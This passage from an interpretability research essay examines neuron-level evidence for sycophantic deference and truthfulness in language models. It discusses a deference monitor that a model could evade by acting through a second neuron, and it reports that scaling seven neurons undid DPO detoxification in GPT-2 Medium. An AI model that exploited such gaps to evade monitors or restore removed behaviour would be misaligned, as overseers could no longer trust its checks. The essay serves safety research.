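| Outputs read | Met | Met | Not run | Not run | Not run |

Some of these entries involve judgement. The opinion heads pass the matched control because the label-swapped questions changed the correct letter without adding an opinion. The verdict neurons are compared with other components whose output vectors also promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". Ahmad and colleagues found that many of these components had no effect on the verdict or opposed it.

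Stability is also hard to compare across studies. Eight of the ten strongest opinion heads stayed the same when the question format changed, a Jaccard similarity of 0.67. This is slightly below Cavus and colleagues' threshold of 0.7, but they tested the H-neurons by resampling the same answers, and changing the format is a harder test. When Liu and colleagues used different kinds of prompt pair, 30 to 35 of the 50 neurons they identified were the same, a similarity of roughly 0.43 to 0.54.

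The share of an effect attributed to a neuron depends on the denominator, as the verdict neurons show. Ahmad and colleagues report a figure of 52.7 percent for one neuron in Llama-3-8B, which is the fall in the margin from 7.78 to 3.67 divided by the original margin. But swapping every activation in the model would reverse the verdict and take the margin to −7.78. The neuron therefore produces 4.11 points of a 15.56-point difference, or 26 percent. By the same calculation, the pairs of neurons in the other models produce 27 to 28 percent, so the neurons account for less than half of the difference in every model.

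Most of the "not run" entries would take little work to fill. For example, the second-guessing neurons lack a random control, which could follow the one Liu and colleagues ran for refusal in Qwen3-4B. They found that ablating the selected neurons reduced the model's preference for refusal words by 64 percent, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2 percent.

### Is reliable control enough?

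Many engineers would consider much of this standard unnecessary. In a 2025 essay discussed by Joshi and colleagues, Neel Nanda and others argue that researchers should judge interpretability by its results on well-chosen practical tasks. If scaling a few neurons reliably made an assistant more truthful and did no harm, a developer would have little reason to care whether falsehoods originate in those neurons.

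This is right when the developer can measure the outcome that matters on the kinds of prompt the model will receive, and can undo the change if it goes wrong. For example, a company whose assistant answers medical exam questions could count correct, false and declined answers with and without the intervention. The company would still need to run every test for control in the standard. It should also compare the intervention with simpler remedies, such as telling the model to be truthful, which worked almost as well as steering in Llama-3.2-3B.

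Joshi and colleagues reply that passing a practical test predicts success elsewhere only if the test rules out explanations that would hold on the test but fail elsewhere. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes on sparse-autoencoder features that fail on new kinds of data. They also accept that how precisely a variable must be identified depends on the use. A classifier only has to separate two classes. Steering may need the right group of related dimensions, while editing a piece of knowledge requires isolating the individual variable.

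One could answer that wider testing would catch such failures without any theory of the mechanism. In the Qwen3.5-2B experiment, a developer who tested only whether the model gave way to challenges would have seen a perfect result from ablation and released a model that no longer corrected common misconceptions. The developer could have predicted this by knowing that the neurons make the model second-guess claims in general, but could also have found it with a second benchmark.

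Benchmarks are a poor substitute for causal evidence when they cannot cover the cases that matter. Suppose a developer monitors neuron A and treats its inactivity as evidence that the model is not deferring to a user. If neuron B can also cause deference on its own, the model can defer while A is inactive, and the monitor would miss it. Testing would not reveal this problem if A and B were always active together on the test prompts. Treating a neuron's inactivity as an assurance therefore requires evidence that the behavior cannot occur while that neuron is inactive.

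Claims to have removed a behavior need similar evidence, especially if someone may try to restore it. DPO made GPT-2 Medium much less toxic on ordinary prompts, but multiplying the input weights of seven neurons by ten brought the toxicity back. The original improvement would still help a developer who wanted fewer insults in everyday use, but it would not support a promise that nobody could make the model abusive again once its weights were published.
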